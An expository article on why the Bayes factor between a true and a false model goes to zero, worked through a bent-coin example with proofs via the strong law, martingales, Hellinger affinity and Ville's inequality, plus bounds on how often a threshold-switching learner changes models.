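# Convergence of the Bayes factor: when a learner comparing two models settles on the true one

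## Two models, one stream of data and a rule for switching

The Bayes factor compares two models of the same data by dividing the probability that one model gave to the data by the probability that the other gave. A learner can update this number after each observation and use it to decide which model to work with. If one of the models is true and the observations help distinguish them, the learner should eventually settle on the true model. Under certain conditions, this can be proved: with probability one, the Bayes factor for the false model over the true one goes to zero, and the learner switches models only finitely many times. These conditions can fail when the learner chooses its own observations or when both models are wrong.

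According to *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), Harold Jeffreys developed the Bayes factor from 1935 on to weigh the evidence for a scientific theory, and the name seems to come from I. J. Good. Good credited Alan Turing with finding the same method independently at about the same time.

### Two models of a coin

A data-generating model is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite sequence of observations. These probabilities must be consistent, so for coin flips, the probabilities of "heads, tails, heads" and "heads, tails, tails" must add up to the probability of "heads, tails". The observations may be independent, or each may depend on all the earlier ones.

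A bent coin lands heads with probability 0.75 on every toss, independently of the other tosses. A learner has two models of the coin. The true model, P, puts the probability of heads at 0.75, and the false model, Q, puts it at 0.5. The learner knows both models in full but doesn't know which one is true. P assigns the sequence heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.141, and Q assigns it 0.125.

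For observations x₁, …, xₙ the Bayes factor, written as false over true, is

Bₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ).

After heads, tails, heads, the ratio is 0.125/0.141, or 0.89. A value below 1 means the true model is ahead, and convergence to zero means success. Only an onlooker can label the models "true" and "false"; the learner doesn't know which is which and could equally well track the inverse ratio.

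For the coin the arithmetic is very simple. Each head multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.25 = 2. After n tosses with h heads, then,

Bₙ = 2ⁿ / 3ʰ.

The order of the tosses drops out, so a learner that noted only the number of heads would arrive at the same ratio.

When neither model has free parameters, as here, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. (If a model has unknown parameters, its probabilities must first be averaged over a prior distribution on them.) Kass and Raftery also describe an interpretation that does not require either model to be true. Each model's score for an observation is the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that outcome. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between the two models' total scores, so it shows which model has predicted better so far.

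### From the ratio to the odds

The learner may have had an opinion before the first toss. Write Pr(Q) and Pr(P) for its prior probabilities, and call Pr(Q)/Pr(P) the prior odds. Bayes' theorem gives the probabilities after the data:

Pr(Q | data) = Pr(data | Q) × Pr(Q) / Pr(data)

Pr(P | data) = Pr(data | P) × Pr(P) / Pr(data)

Divide the first line by the second. The term Pr(data) cancels, which is a relief, because nobody can compute it without listing every hypothesis that might be true. What remains is the odds form of the theorem:

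posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

If P and Q are the only candidates, the posterior probability of the true model is 1/(1 + posterior odds). If the learner also considers other hypotheses, Pr(Q | data) is still at most the posterior odds, because the odds are Pr(Q | data) divided by Pr(P | data), which is at most 1.

The prior odds are fixed and all the evidence enters through the Bayes factor, so a Bayes factor that converges to zero eventually outweighs any finite prior odds. Suppose the learner begins with prior odds of K in favour of the false model. Its posterior odds fall below a small number ε once the Bayes factor falls below ε/K. That threshold is positive for any finite K, so a Bayes factor converging to zero will eventually pass it. The exception is a learner that gave the true model a prior probability of zero. Its prior odds are infinite, and they stay infinite when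 multiplied by any positive Bayes factor.

The prior odds need not be precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) points out that if a learner can say only that the prior odds lie between two bounds, the posterior odds lie between those bounds multiplied by the Bayes factor. As the Bayes factor shrinks towards zero, so does the whole interval.

### Two rules for changing models

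When a learner has to act, it must often work with one model at a time. The obvious rule is to adopt whichever model has a posterior probability above one half, and to keep the current one in a tie. The learner therefore holds Q while the posterior odds of Q against P are above 1, and P while they are below 1. If the prior odds are even, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor, so the learner only has to check whether the Bayes factor is above or below 1.

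Under the other rule, the learner stays with its current model until the rival's Bayes factor against that model exceeds a switching threshold α, a fixed number above 1. Since Bₙ is the ratio of false over true, a learner using P switches when Bₙ rises above α, and a learner using Q switches when Bₙ falls below 1/α. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an economic agent that follows this rule and whose actions also affect its data.

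Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, applies the same rule to buyers who start out trusting a seller's quality test but may come to believe it is worthless. Ko notes that some histories lead such a buyer to abandon the correct model.

Ba justifies the inertia by arguing that changing a model is a bigger step than changing an estimate. For someone working in classical mechanics, the gravitational constant is a parameter to measure more precisely, while quantum mechanics is a different theory with different parameters, and switching to it takes physical or mental effort. The threshold can represent that effort or simply attachment to the status quo. It could differ between the two directions of switching, but Ba uses the same threshold for both to simplify the notation.

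A threshold also keeps the learner from rebuilding its plans on very little evidence, since a single observation can reverse the order of two nearly level models. With even prior odds, a threshold of 2 requires a posterior probability of two thirds before a switch, and a threshold of 19 requires 0.95. Kass and Raftery suggest a rough verbal scale on which a ratio between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention" and strong evidence begins at 20. Anyone following that scale would set the threshold α well above 2. However, a learner using the wrong model takes longer to switch when α is higher.

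### Twelve tosses

The table shows twelve tosses of the bent coin. The learner starts on the true model with even prior odds. The last two columns give the model the learner holds after each toss, first under the posterior rule, then under the threshold rule with α = 2.

| Toss | Result | Bₙ | Posterior probability of P | Posterior rule | Threshold rule, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 0.67 | 0.60 | P | P |
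| 2 | tails | 1.33 | 0.43 | Q | P |
| 3 | heads | 0.89 | 0.53 | P | P |
| 4 | heads | 0.59 | 0.63 | P | P |
| 5 | tails | 1.19 | 0.46 | Q | P |
| 6 | tails | 2.37 | 0.30 | Q | Q |
| 7 | heads | 1.58 | 0.39 | Q | Q |
| 8 | heads | 1.05 | 0.49 | Q | Q |
| 9 | heads | 0.70 | 0.59 | P | Q |
| 10 | heads | 0.47 | 0.68 | P | P |
| 11 | heads | 0.31 | 0.76 | P | P |
| 12 | heads | 0.21 | 0.83 | P | P |

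Under the posterior rule, the learner switches four times, at tosses 2, 3, 5 and 9. Under the threshold rule, it switches twice. It leaves the true model at toss 6, when the ratio passes 2, and returns at toss 10, when the ratio drops below one half, although P has been ahead since toss 9. With a threshold of 3, it would never have switched, because the ratio peaks at 2.37.

Nine heads in twelve tosses is exactly the true rate, but the tails came early, while the ratio was still close to 1. If the nine heads had come first and the three tails last, the ratio would have ended at the same 0.21 without rising above 1, and neither rule would have produced a switch. So the number of switches depends on the order of the tosses, even though the final ratio does not. A bad start is not that rare either. The bent coin opens with two tails one time in sixteen, which raises the ratio to 4.

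### A hundred tosses, and then all of them

Suppose the learner tosses the coin 100 times and gets 72 heads. The Bayes factor is 2¹⁰⁰/3⁷², or about 0.000056, which favors the true model by nearly 18,000 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through this case. If the learner had initially thought a fair coin 100 times more plausible than the bent one, the posterior odds would still be only 0.0056. With prior odds of a million to 1, however, the posterior odds would still favor the fair coin by about 56 to 1. The Bayes factor therefore "overwhelms any prior odds" as the number of tosses grows, but not necessarily within a hundred tosses.

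Learners who start with opposite opinions come to agree in the same way. QuantEcon's economics lecture *Likelihood Ratio Processes and Bayesian Learning* illustrates this by updating prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 on the same stream of data. If two learners give the bent coin those prior probabilities, their posteriors are 0.55 and 0.95 after the twelve tosses in the table, and both are above 0.999 after the hundred tosses.

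Even after a hundred tosses, a long enough run of tails would bring the ratio back up. The learner settles if, from some time on, it holds one model and never leaves it. A guarantee that it will settle therefore has to be about the entire infinite sequence of tosses, and it cannot cover every such sequence. The bent coin could in principle land tails for ever, and the ratio would then double with every toss. But under P, the probability of n tails in a row is 0.25ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

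The phrase "almost surely" sets aside exceptions of this sort. A statement holds almost surely under P if the set of sequences on which it fails has probability zero under P. Whether it holds almost surely therefore depends on the model. For example, the share of heads tends to 0.75 almost surely under P, but with probability zero under Q. An event may also be almost sure to happen eventually even though nobody can say by when.

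Suppose the Bayes factor goes to zero along some sequence. Then it eventually falls below any given positive level and stays there. Under the posterior rule, the learner holds P for good once the Bayes factor stays below 1 divided by the prior odds. Under the threshold rule, the level is 1/α. Once the Bayes factor stays below that, a learner on Q switches to P, and a learner on P stays, because switching to Q would take a Bayes factor above α. The learner therefore settles on the true model under both rules, for any finite prior odds and any finite threshold. A weaker condition may not be enough. If the Bayes factor stayed between 1/α and α forever, a learner on the threshold rule would keep whichever model it held, right or wrong.

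### How much one toss is worth

The ratio tends to fall because, when the true model generates the data, its logarithm goes down on average at each toss. The size of that average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced for the problem of telling two statistical populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. For a single observation with possible values x it is

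D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) ),

the average log likelihood ratio in favour of the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions coincide. For the two coins,

D(P‖Q) = 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131.

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. With base-2 logarithms, the same quantity is 0.189 bits. The online note *Kullback Leibler Distance (KL)* describes the figure in bits as the average extra message length per toss when someone records the results in a code designed for the wrong coin.

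The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the coin were fair and the bent-coin model false, the divergence would be 0.144 nats, so evidence for the true model would accumulate slightly faster than it does with this bent coin.

Over 100 tosses of the bent coin, the log ratio falls by 13.1 nats on average. A run with exactly 75 heads produces this fall and leaves a ratio of about two in a million. The run with 72 heads ended with a ratio 27 times higher because it had three fewer heads, and each head replaced by a tail triples the ratio. The true model stays ahead as long as heads make up more than about 63 per cent of the tosses.

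The divergence also determines how many extra tosses the learner needs to overcome a bad prior. A factor of ten in the prior odds is 2.30 nats, so each factor of ten in favour of the fair coin adds roughly 18 tosses. Prior odds of a million to one add about 106.

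## Proving that the Bayes factor goes to zero

An average fall of 0.131 nats per toss doesn't yet prove that the bent coin's ratio goes to zero on almost every sequence. Three quite different arguments supply the proof. The simplest setting for all of them has independent observations X₁, X₂, … that share one distribution, P under the true model and Q under the false one, with P ≠ Q. Each observation then multiplies the Bayes factor by

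R = Q(X) / P(X),

and Bₙ is the product of n independent copies of R (for the coin, 2/3 or 2). Observations that depend on one another, or whose distribution changes over time, need extra conditions.

### Averaging the logarithms

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, log Bₙ = log R₁ + … + log Rₙ. By the strong law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean converges almost surely to that mean. The mean of log R under P is −D(P‖Q), so

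(1/n) log Bₙ → −D(P‖Q) almost surely.

It remains to show that the divergence is strictly positive. Hansen and Sargent, in *Likelihood Ratio and Score Processes*, use a picture in which the curve log r lies below its tangent r − 1 and touches it only at r = 1. The mean of R under P is at most 1, so the mean of log R is at most 0. It can equal 0 only if R is always 1, which means P and Q are the same distribution.

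The proof also shows how fast Bₙ goes to zero. For any c smaller than the divergence, Bₙ is almost surely below e^(−cn) from some n onward. For the bent coin, the long-run rate is a factor of 0.877 per toss, which halves Bₙ about every 5.3 tosses.

Random variation hides the rate at first. After n tosses, the log ratio has an average of −0.131n and a standard deviation of 0.476√n. The average fall is smaller than one standard deviation until about 13 tosses, which is why the learner can switch between the two models so often in twelve tosses. At 100 tosses, the standard deviation is 4.8, little more than a third of the average fall of 13.1.

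The usual statement of the strong law needs a finite mean, but the divergence can be infinite. Suppose the observations are positive whole numbers, and the true model gives k a probability proportional to 1/k² while the false model gives it 2⁻ᵏ. For large k, the log ratio is close to −0.69k, and its mean is minus infinity because the sum of k × 1/k² diverges. The ratio still goes to zero, but the proof needs an additional step. It replaces every value of log R below −M with −M, applies the strong law to this truncated version, and then lets M grow. This works because the positive part of log R always has a finite mean (log r is smaller than r). When the divergence is infinite, the ratio falls faster than any exponential.

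Chatterjee, Maitra and Bhattacharya (2017), in *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors*, credit two 2004 papers, one by Walker and one by Walker, Damien and Lenk, with almost sure convergence for independent, identically distributed data. They extend the result to dependent data and to models with parameters, with the same kind of exponential rate. The extension uses a 2009 theorem by Shalizi about the limit of the log posterior. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite–Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, reports that Shalizi's theory is incorrect and gives a counterexample to its theorem on how fast posteriors concentrate. Chatterjee and colleagues use a different theorem from that theory, so their result may well hold, but that step needs checking before the result is cited. The proof for two fixed models and independent data doesn't depend on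 Shalizi's work.

### Betting against the true model

The next argument uses betting instead of logarithms. A casino takes bets on the bent coin at odds that are fair under P. One unit staked on heads returns 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 if the coin lands heads, and one unit staked on tails returns 4 if it lands tails. A gambler who believes the coin is fair bets half of their current fortune on each side at every toss. Each toss then multiplies the fortune by R, so a fortune that starts at 1 equals Bₙ after n tosses.

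Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, build a whole approach to statistical testing on this correspondence. In their account, the likelihood ratio of Q against P is the wealth of a gambler who bets against P in the way that would be best if Q were true. If P is true, the game is fair:

E[R] = Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) = 1.

The expected value of the next ratio, given everything observed so far, is therefore the present ratio. This makes Bₙ a martingale under P, and it is nonnegative because the gambler's wealth never falls below zero.

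Whether a quantity is a martingale depends on which model defines the expectation. If the coin were fair, the mean of R would be 4/3 and the gambler would expect to get richer. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) uses the same two coins but tests the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so its martingale is the inverse ratio, 3ʰ/2ⁿ. QuantEcon shows that the posterior probability is a martingale under the learner's own mixed beliefs.

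According to Shafer and colleagues, Jean Ville brought martingales into probability theory in a 1939 thesis, already interpreting them in terms of betting. The thesis also contains what is now called Ville's inequality, a bound on how high the fortune is likely to climb. Joseph Doob took up martingales in the 1940s. The proof here uses Doob's theorem that a nonnegative martingale converges almost surely to a finite limit.

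The Bayes factor Bₙ converges almost surely because a gambler can't expect to profit from the ups and downs of a fair game. Given two levels a < b, suppose a second gambler buys a share in the first gambler's fortune, Bₙ, whenever it is below a, and sells the share once Bₙ is above b. Each completed round earns at least b − a. The second gambler can lose money only on a share still unsold at the end, and can lose at most a, since Bₙ can't drop below zero. But the second gambler's expected profit is zero, so the expected number of completed rounds is at most a/(b − a). Bₙ therefore almost surely crosses from below a to above b only finitely often. Since this holds for every pair of levels, Bₙ almost surely doesn't oscillate forever. The probability that it goes to infinity is also zero, because its mean never exceeds 1.

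So Bₙ has a limit, and we only need to rule out a positive one. If Bₙ converged to some L > 0, then Bₙ₊₁/Bₙ, which is the next factor R, would converge to L/L = 1. The coin's factors are always 2/3 or 2, so no sequence of tosses gives a positive limit. In general, if P and Q differ, R falls outside some interval around 1 with a fixed positive probability. Since the draws are independent, this almost surely happens infinitely often, so the factors can't converge to 1 and the limit of Bₙ must be zero.

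Zhou (2023) sets as an exercise the general result that a product of independent, identically distributed, nonnegative factors with mean 1 goes to zero almost surely, unless the factors always equal 1. A lemma in *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning* (2019) makes the last step quantitative. If there are m possible outcomes and the two models' probabilities for one of them differ by Δ, then with probability at least Δ/m the next observation lowers the ratio by at least the fraction Δ/m. For the coin, this guarantees a drop of at least an eighth with probability at least an eighth. The bound is very loose, since the ratio actually drops by a third with probability three quarters. The lemma is useful because it applies after any history, so the observations needn't be independent.

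The betting argument works whether or not the log ratio has a finite mean, but it gives no rate of convergence. A learner can't tell from this argument alone whether to expect a thousand tosses or a billion.

### Taking the square root

The Hellinger affinity of two distributions is

ρ = Σ √( P(x) Q(x) ),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous observations. It is 1 if the distributions are equal and 0 if they never overlap. For the two coins,

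ρ = √(0.75 × 0.5) + √(0.25 × 0.5) = 0.6124 + 0.3536 = 0.9659.

The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. The affinity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, so it is below 1 whenever the distributions differ. For these two coins, the angle is exactly 15 degrees.

The affinity is also the mean of √R under P, since P(x) × √(Q(x)/P(x)) = √(P(x)Q(x)). The observations are independent, so the means multiply:

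E[√Bₙ] = ρⁿ.

*Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances* (2025) traces the use of this product rule to a 1948 paper by Kakutani. Rare, enormous values of Bₙ keep its mean at 1. Taking the square root shrinks these values, so the mean of √Bₙ falls exponentially.

The rest takes two standard tools. Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Applied to √Bₙ, it gives, for any ε > 0,

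P(Bₙ ≥ ε) ≤ ρⁿ / √ε.

These bounds form a geometric series, so their sum over all n is finite. By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of the events happen. So Bₙ is almost surely below ε from some time on. This holds for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each case fails with probability zero, and there are countably many cases, so the probability that any of them fails is also zero. Therefore Bₙ → 0 almost surely.

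Apart from independence, this proof requires only that P and Q differ. It doesn't use the log ratio, so it doesn't matter whether the log ratio's mean is finite. In the example with whole numbers, the divergence is infinite, but the affinity is 0.957 and the proof works without truncation.

The proof also gives a rate of convergence if ε shrinks with n. With ε = e^(−cn), the sum stays finite as long as c is below −2 log ρ. *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (2016) identifies −2 log ρ as the Rényi divergence of order 1/2. An inequality in *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) implies that this never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the coin, the Rényi divergence is 0.069 nats per toss and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.131, so the square-root proof guarantees only about half the rate that the strong law gives.

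The square-root argument gives a bound for every fixed n, while the strong law covers only the limit. With ε = 1, the probability that the false model fits at least as well as the true one after 100 tosses is at most 0.9659¹⁰⁰, or 0.031. The exact probability is 0.005. Hansen and Sargent point out that any power between 0 and 1 can replace the square root, and that the best choice gives the true exponential rate at which this probability falls. For the coin, the best power is 0.512, which improves on 0.9659 only in the fifth decimal place.

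Gubinelli (2021), in *Some applications of martingale theory (II)*, finishes the argument without the Borel-Cantelli lemma. Dividing √Bₙ by its mean ρⁿ gives another nonnegative martingale, so along almost every sequence it converges to a finite limit and stays bounded. Squaring this bound shows that Bₙ is at most a constant times ρ²ⁿ, where the constant depends on the sequence. For the coin, ρ² is 0.933.

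### When one model gives an outcome probability zero

The calculation that gave E[R] = 1 relies on an unstated assumption that Q gives no probability to outcomes that are impossible under P. Outcomes with P(x) = 0 never occur under P, so the sum of P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) runs only over outcomes with P(x) > 0 and equals the total probability that Q gives to them. If Q gives some probability to outcomes with P(x) = 0, that part is missing from the sum and the mean of R is below 1. The Bayes factor is then a supermartingale, and the gambler's game is unfavourable.

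The mean stays at 1 only if Q gives probability zero to every event that P gives probability zero. This is called absolute continuity of Q with respect to P, and *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) gives it as the condition for the likelihood ratio to be a martingale. QuantEcon's *Likelihood Ratio Processes* meets this condition by assuming that both models allow the same range of outcomes. If the true model allows an outcome that the false one excludes, the mean is still 1, but the ratio drops to zero when that outcome occurs and stays there.

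Both effects appear when a learner draws balls from an urn and puts each one back. Under the true model, a ball is red with probability 1/2, white with probability 1/2, and never blue. The table lists three possible false models.

| Q: red, white, blue | R after red | R after white | Mean of R under P | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.71 |
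| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

If the false model assigns probability 1 to white, the ratio doubles with every white ball and drops to zero at the first red one, but it is still a martingale. If the false model assigns probability 1/2 to blue, the ratio halves at every draw, whatever the colour, because each ball that isn't blue counts against the false model. In the last row, the false model excludes red and the true model excludes blue. The ratio stays at 1 until the first red ball and is zero from then on, so its mean after n draws is the probability of no red ball, 2⁻ⁿ.

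The ratio goes to zero almost surely in all three cases. Doob's theorem also covers nonnegative supermartingales, since the second gambler does no better in an unfavourable game than in a fair one. The square-root proof doesn't use the mean of R, so it still applies. In the first and last rows, R can be zero and the divergence is infinite, but the strong law isn't needed there because a red ball will almost surely turn up, and a single one makes the ratio zero from then on. A blue ball would send the ratio to infinity and refute the true model, but it has probability zero under P.

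### A mean of 1 and a limit of 0

In the martingale case, the Bayes factor has mean 1 at every n, but it converges to 0 along almost every sequence. Hansen and Sargent state both facts in a single proposition, and QuantEcon calls this a "peculiar property". The all-white model in the urn shows how both can be true. After n draws, the Bayes factor is 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is therefore 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1, and all of it comes from the sequence in which every draw is white, which becomes less likely as n grows.

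For the coin, the mean is spread over more sequences, but they are just as atypical. A sequence contributes its probability under P times its Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is Q over P, so this product is the sequence's probability under Q. The mean therefore comes from sequences with about half heads, which are typical of a fair coin but not of the bent coin being tossed. The table gives the figures for 100 tosses.

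| Heads in 100 tosses | Bayes factor | Probability under P | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 or more | below 1 | 0.9948 | 0.0033 |
| 61 to 63 | 1.1 to 10 | 0.0045 | 0.0143 |
| 40 to 60 | 30 to 10¹¹ | 0.0007 | 0.9648 |
| 39 or fewer | above 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0176 |

The bent coin gives 64 or more heads in more than 99 per cent of runs, but those runs together contribute only a third of one per cent of the mean Bayes factor. Nearly all of the mean comes from runs with 40 to 60 heads, which happen about once in 1,460 attempts. For example, the probability of getting exactly 50 heads is 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ and the Bayes factor is then 1.77 million, so this outcome contributes 0.08 to the mean.

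The split becomes more extreme with more tosses. After 1,000 tosses, about 99.9 per cent of the mean comes from runs with 450 to 550 heads, and the bent coin produces such a run with probability below 10⁻⁴¹. On a run with half heads, the log ratio grows by 0.144 nats per toss, which is the divergence in the opposite direction, D(Q‖P). As n grows, these runs become less likely under the bent coin, but their ratios grow enough to keep the mean at 1 for every finite n.

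The mean of the limit is nevertheless 0. The limit and the mean can be swapped only if very large values contribute negligibly to the mean for all n at once. This condition, called uniform integrability, fails here. Even without it, Fatou's lemma shows that for nonnegative quantities the mean of the limit can't be larger than the limit of the means. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* uses the lemma for a short proof of convergence. The ratio Bₙ has a limit by Doob's theorem, and the mean of √Bₙ goes to zero. By the lemma, the square root of the limit then has mean zero, and because it is nonnegative, it is zero almost surely.

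The phenomenon also occurs outside model comparison. Hansen and Sargent mention a 2012 paper by Martin that uses the same type of result to argue that cumulative returns on some long-dated assets must have fat tails.

Anyone who checks the mean by simulation will probably conclude that something is wrong. QuantEcon simulates 50,000 paths of a similar example and explains that plain averaging would take far too much computer time. For the coin, runs of 100 tosses with at most 55 heads account for 86 per cent of the mean. Such a run occurs on average about once in 100,000 simulated runs, so the mean of 50,000 runs will usually come out far below 1.

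## Counting the switches and bounding the last one

Because Bₙ goes to zero, there is a toss T from which it stays below 1/α. A learner with switching threshold α holds P from then on. Its last switch comes at toss T or earlier, so it switches at most T times.

T is finite for almost every sequence, but it varies between sequences and has no upper bound. At any toss, there is some chance that the bent coin has landed tails every time so far. The probability that the learner holds P at toss n therefore approaches 1, but there is no fixed toss after which it stays at 1.

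Almost sure convergence guarantees that there is a last switch, but its timing is random. In a proof about a patient seller, Ko incorrectly infers from this convergence that there is a fixed period from which buyers hold the true model with probability one. The result about the seller still holds, because the argument works equally well with a period from which that probability is close enough to one.

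Ko's definition of a model that "eventually persists" requires the probability of holding it at time t to tend to 1, which is weaker than settling. For example, a learner that drops the true model for a single toss at toss n with probability 1/n, independently each time, holds it with probability tending to 1 but almost surely leaves it infinitely often. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the paper that introduced the threshold rule, uses a definition that is weaker in another way. It says a model persists if the learner settles on it with positive probability.

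### When the ratio stops somewhere else

Switching can also end when the ratio does not converge to zero. Suppose the ratio converges to a positive limit L. Under the posterior rule with even prior odds, the learner compares the ratio with 1, so it settles on P if L is below 1 and on Q, the wrong model, if L is above 1. The learner could keep switching forever only if L = 1, because the ratio could then keep crossing 1 by smaller and smaller amounts.

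Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, show that the posterior rule can alternate endlessly between a true model and a false one. For any true model that never runs out of uncertain observations, and any probability below 1, they construct a false model whose ratio to the true one keeps crossing 1 with at least that probability.

If one of its two models is true, a learner with a threshold α above 1 almost surely stops switching. To keep switching, it would need the ratio to rise above α and fall below 1/α again and again. A convergent sequence can't do that, and by Doob's theorem the ratio almost surely converges whenever P is true, however uninformative the data. Informative data are needed only to make sure that the learner stops on the right model. Ba also proves that if a learner settles on a false model while a correct one is available, the ratio of the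 correct model to the false one must converge to a value no greater than α. A learner can settle on the false model when its own choices stop producing data that distinguish the two.

### Ville's inequality

A bound on the number of switches needs a bound on how high the ratio can climb when P is true. Ville's inequality provides it. For any c > 1,

P( Bₙ ≥ c for some n ) ≤ 1/c.

The proof returns to the gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the bent coin at fair odds. Suppose the gambler decides to stop as soon as the fortune reaches c, and otherwise to play until toss N. Stopping early can't turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the expected final fortune is still 1 (or less, if the game is unfavourable). If the fortune reached c, the gambler walks away with at least c, and in every other case with at least zero. Therefore

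c × P( Bₙ ≥ c for some n ≤ N ) ≤ 1.

We divide by c and let N grow. Each event is contained in the events for larger N, so the probabilities rise to the probability of ever reaching c, which gives the inequality.

Markov's inequality gives the same bound of 1/c for a single toss chosen in advance. Ville's inequality extends this bound to all tosses at once, which is why *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents it as a version of Markov's inequality that is uniform over time. A learner that starts on the true model with a threshold of 10 therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever leaving it.

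How much of that 10 per cent is real? de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn the inequality into an equation by keeping the terms that the proof throws away. Up to any horizon N,

1 = c × P(reach c by N) + overshoot + losses + remainder.

The overshoot is the expected amount by which the fortune exceeds c when it first reaches c. The losses are what the gambler expects to lose before reaching c because the game is unfavourable, and they are zero in a fair game. The remainder is the expected fortune at toss N on the paths that haven't reached c.

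For the bent coin, the game is fair and the remainder goes to zero as N grows, because the ratio does. The upper bound of 1/α is then loose only because the ratio can overshoot α. A tail doubles the ratio, so the ratio is at most 2α when it first passes α. The probability of ever leaving the true model is therefore between 1/(2α) and 1/α. For a threshold of 10, that is between 5 and 10 per cent.

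The all-white model in the urn shows that the inequality can be exact or loose. On each draw, its ratio doubles or drops to zero, each with probability one half. It reaches 4 with probability 1/4, which is exactly the bound. The bound on reaching at least 3 is 1/3, but the actual probability is still 1/4 because the ratio jumps from 2 to 4.

Ramdas and colleagues consider the inequality "quite tight" in practice and treat overshoot as a minor effect. Whether overshoot is minor depends on how far one observation can move the ratio. De la Peña and colleagues toss a fair coin and use a false model that gives heads a probability of 0.9. The ratio reaches 20 within 50 tosses with probability 0.035, and overshoot accounts for nearly all of the gap between this and the bound of 0.05.

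### Every return makes the next departure less likely

Ville's inequality also holds from any later toss onward, given everything observed up to then. If the ratio is currently b, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most b/c. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* mentions this conditional version only in passing, but counting the switches depends on it.

Start the learner on the true model. It leaves if the ratio rises above α, which has probability at most 1/α. It comes back only when the ratio has fallen below 1/α. To leave a second time, the learner needs the ratio to climb from below 1/α to above α, and the probability of that is at most (1/α)/α = 1/α². The same holds after every return. The probability of at least k departures is therefore at most

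(1/α) × (1/α²)ᵏ⁻¹.

The average number of departures is the sum of these probabilities over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The bounds form a geometric series, so

average number of departures ≤ (1/α) / (1 − 1/α²) = α/(α² − 1).

For α = 10 this is 10/99, or 0.101. The probability of two or more departures is at most one in a thousand.

A learner that starts on the false model adopts the true one only after the ratio falls below 1/α. Each departure from the true model, including the first, then has probability at most 1/α², so the average number of departures is at most 1/(α² − 1), or 0.0101 for α = 10. This learner leaves the true model less often than one that starts on it, because it has already seen evidence for the true model when it adopts it.

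When the ratio goes to zero, the learner returns to the true model every time it leaves, so each departure adds two switches. With a threshold of 10, a learner that starts on the true model makes at most 0.20 switches on average. One that starts on the false model makes at most 1.02, including the one it needs to reach the true model. A learner that gives the two models even odds can calculate in advance that it should expect at most about 0.61 switches in its lifetime.

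These results don't require independent observations, only that the ratio is a nonnegative martingale or supermartingale under the true model. Leike and Hutter state the geometric bound for general levels and credit it to Dubins, who published it in 1962. For levels 1/α and α, the chance of k climbs from the lower level to the upper is at most 1/α²ᵏ. The average 1/(α² − 1) also follows from the buying and selling argument behind Doob's theorem. Unlike that argument, Dubins' bound rules out the possibility that the average comes from a few learners switching a great deal rather than many switching a little.

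The two directions may also have different thresholds. If leaving P takes a ratio above α and leaving Q takes an inverse ratio above β, the same steps give at most β/(αβ − 1) departures from P when the learner starts there. Raising α makes the learner less likely to leave P, which helps only if the learner has guessed correctly that P is the true model.

### The last time the fair coin is ahead

As α falls towards 1, the bound α/(α² − 1) grows without limit, so it is useless for the posterior rule with even prior odds, which switches on the smallest lead. Leike and Hutter's oscillating ratios show that no general bound can exist for that rule. The learner needs some measure of how informative the observations are, and the Hellinger affinity ρ provides one. For the two coins, ρ is 0.9659.

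The square-root proof showed that the fair-coin model is ahead after n tosses with probability at most ρⁿ. The probability that it is ahead at toss N or at any later toss is at most the sum of these bounds,

ρᴺ + ρᴺ⁺¹ + ρᴺ⁺² + … = ρᴺ/(1 − ρ).

At N = 231 this comes to 0.0098. The chance that the false coin is ahead at or after toss 231 is therefore below 1 per cent, and so is the chance that the learner hasn't settled by then.

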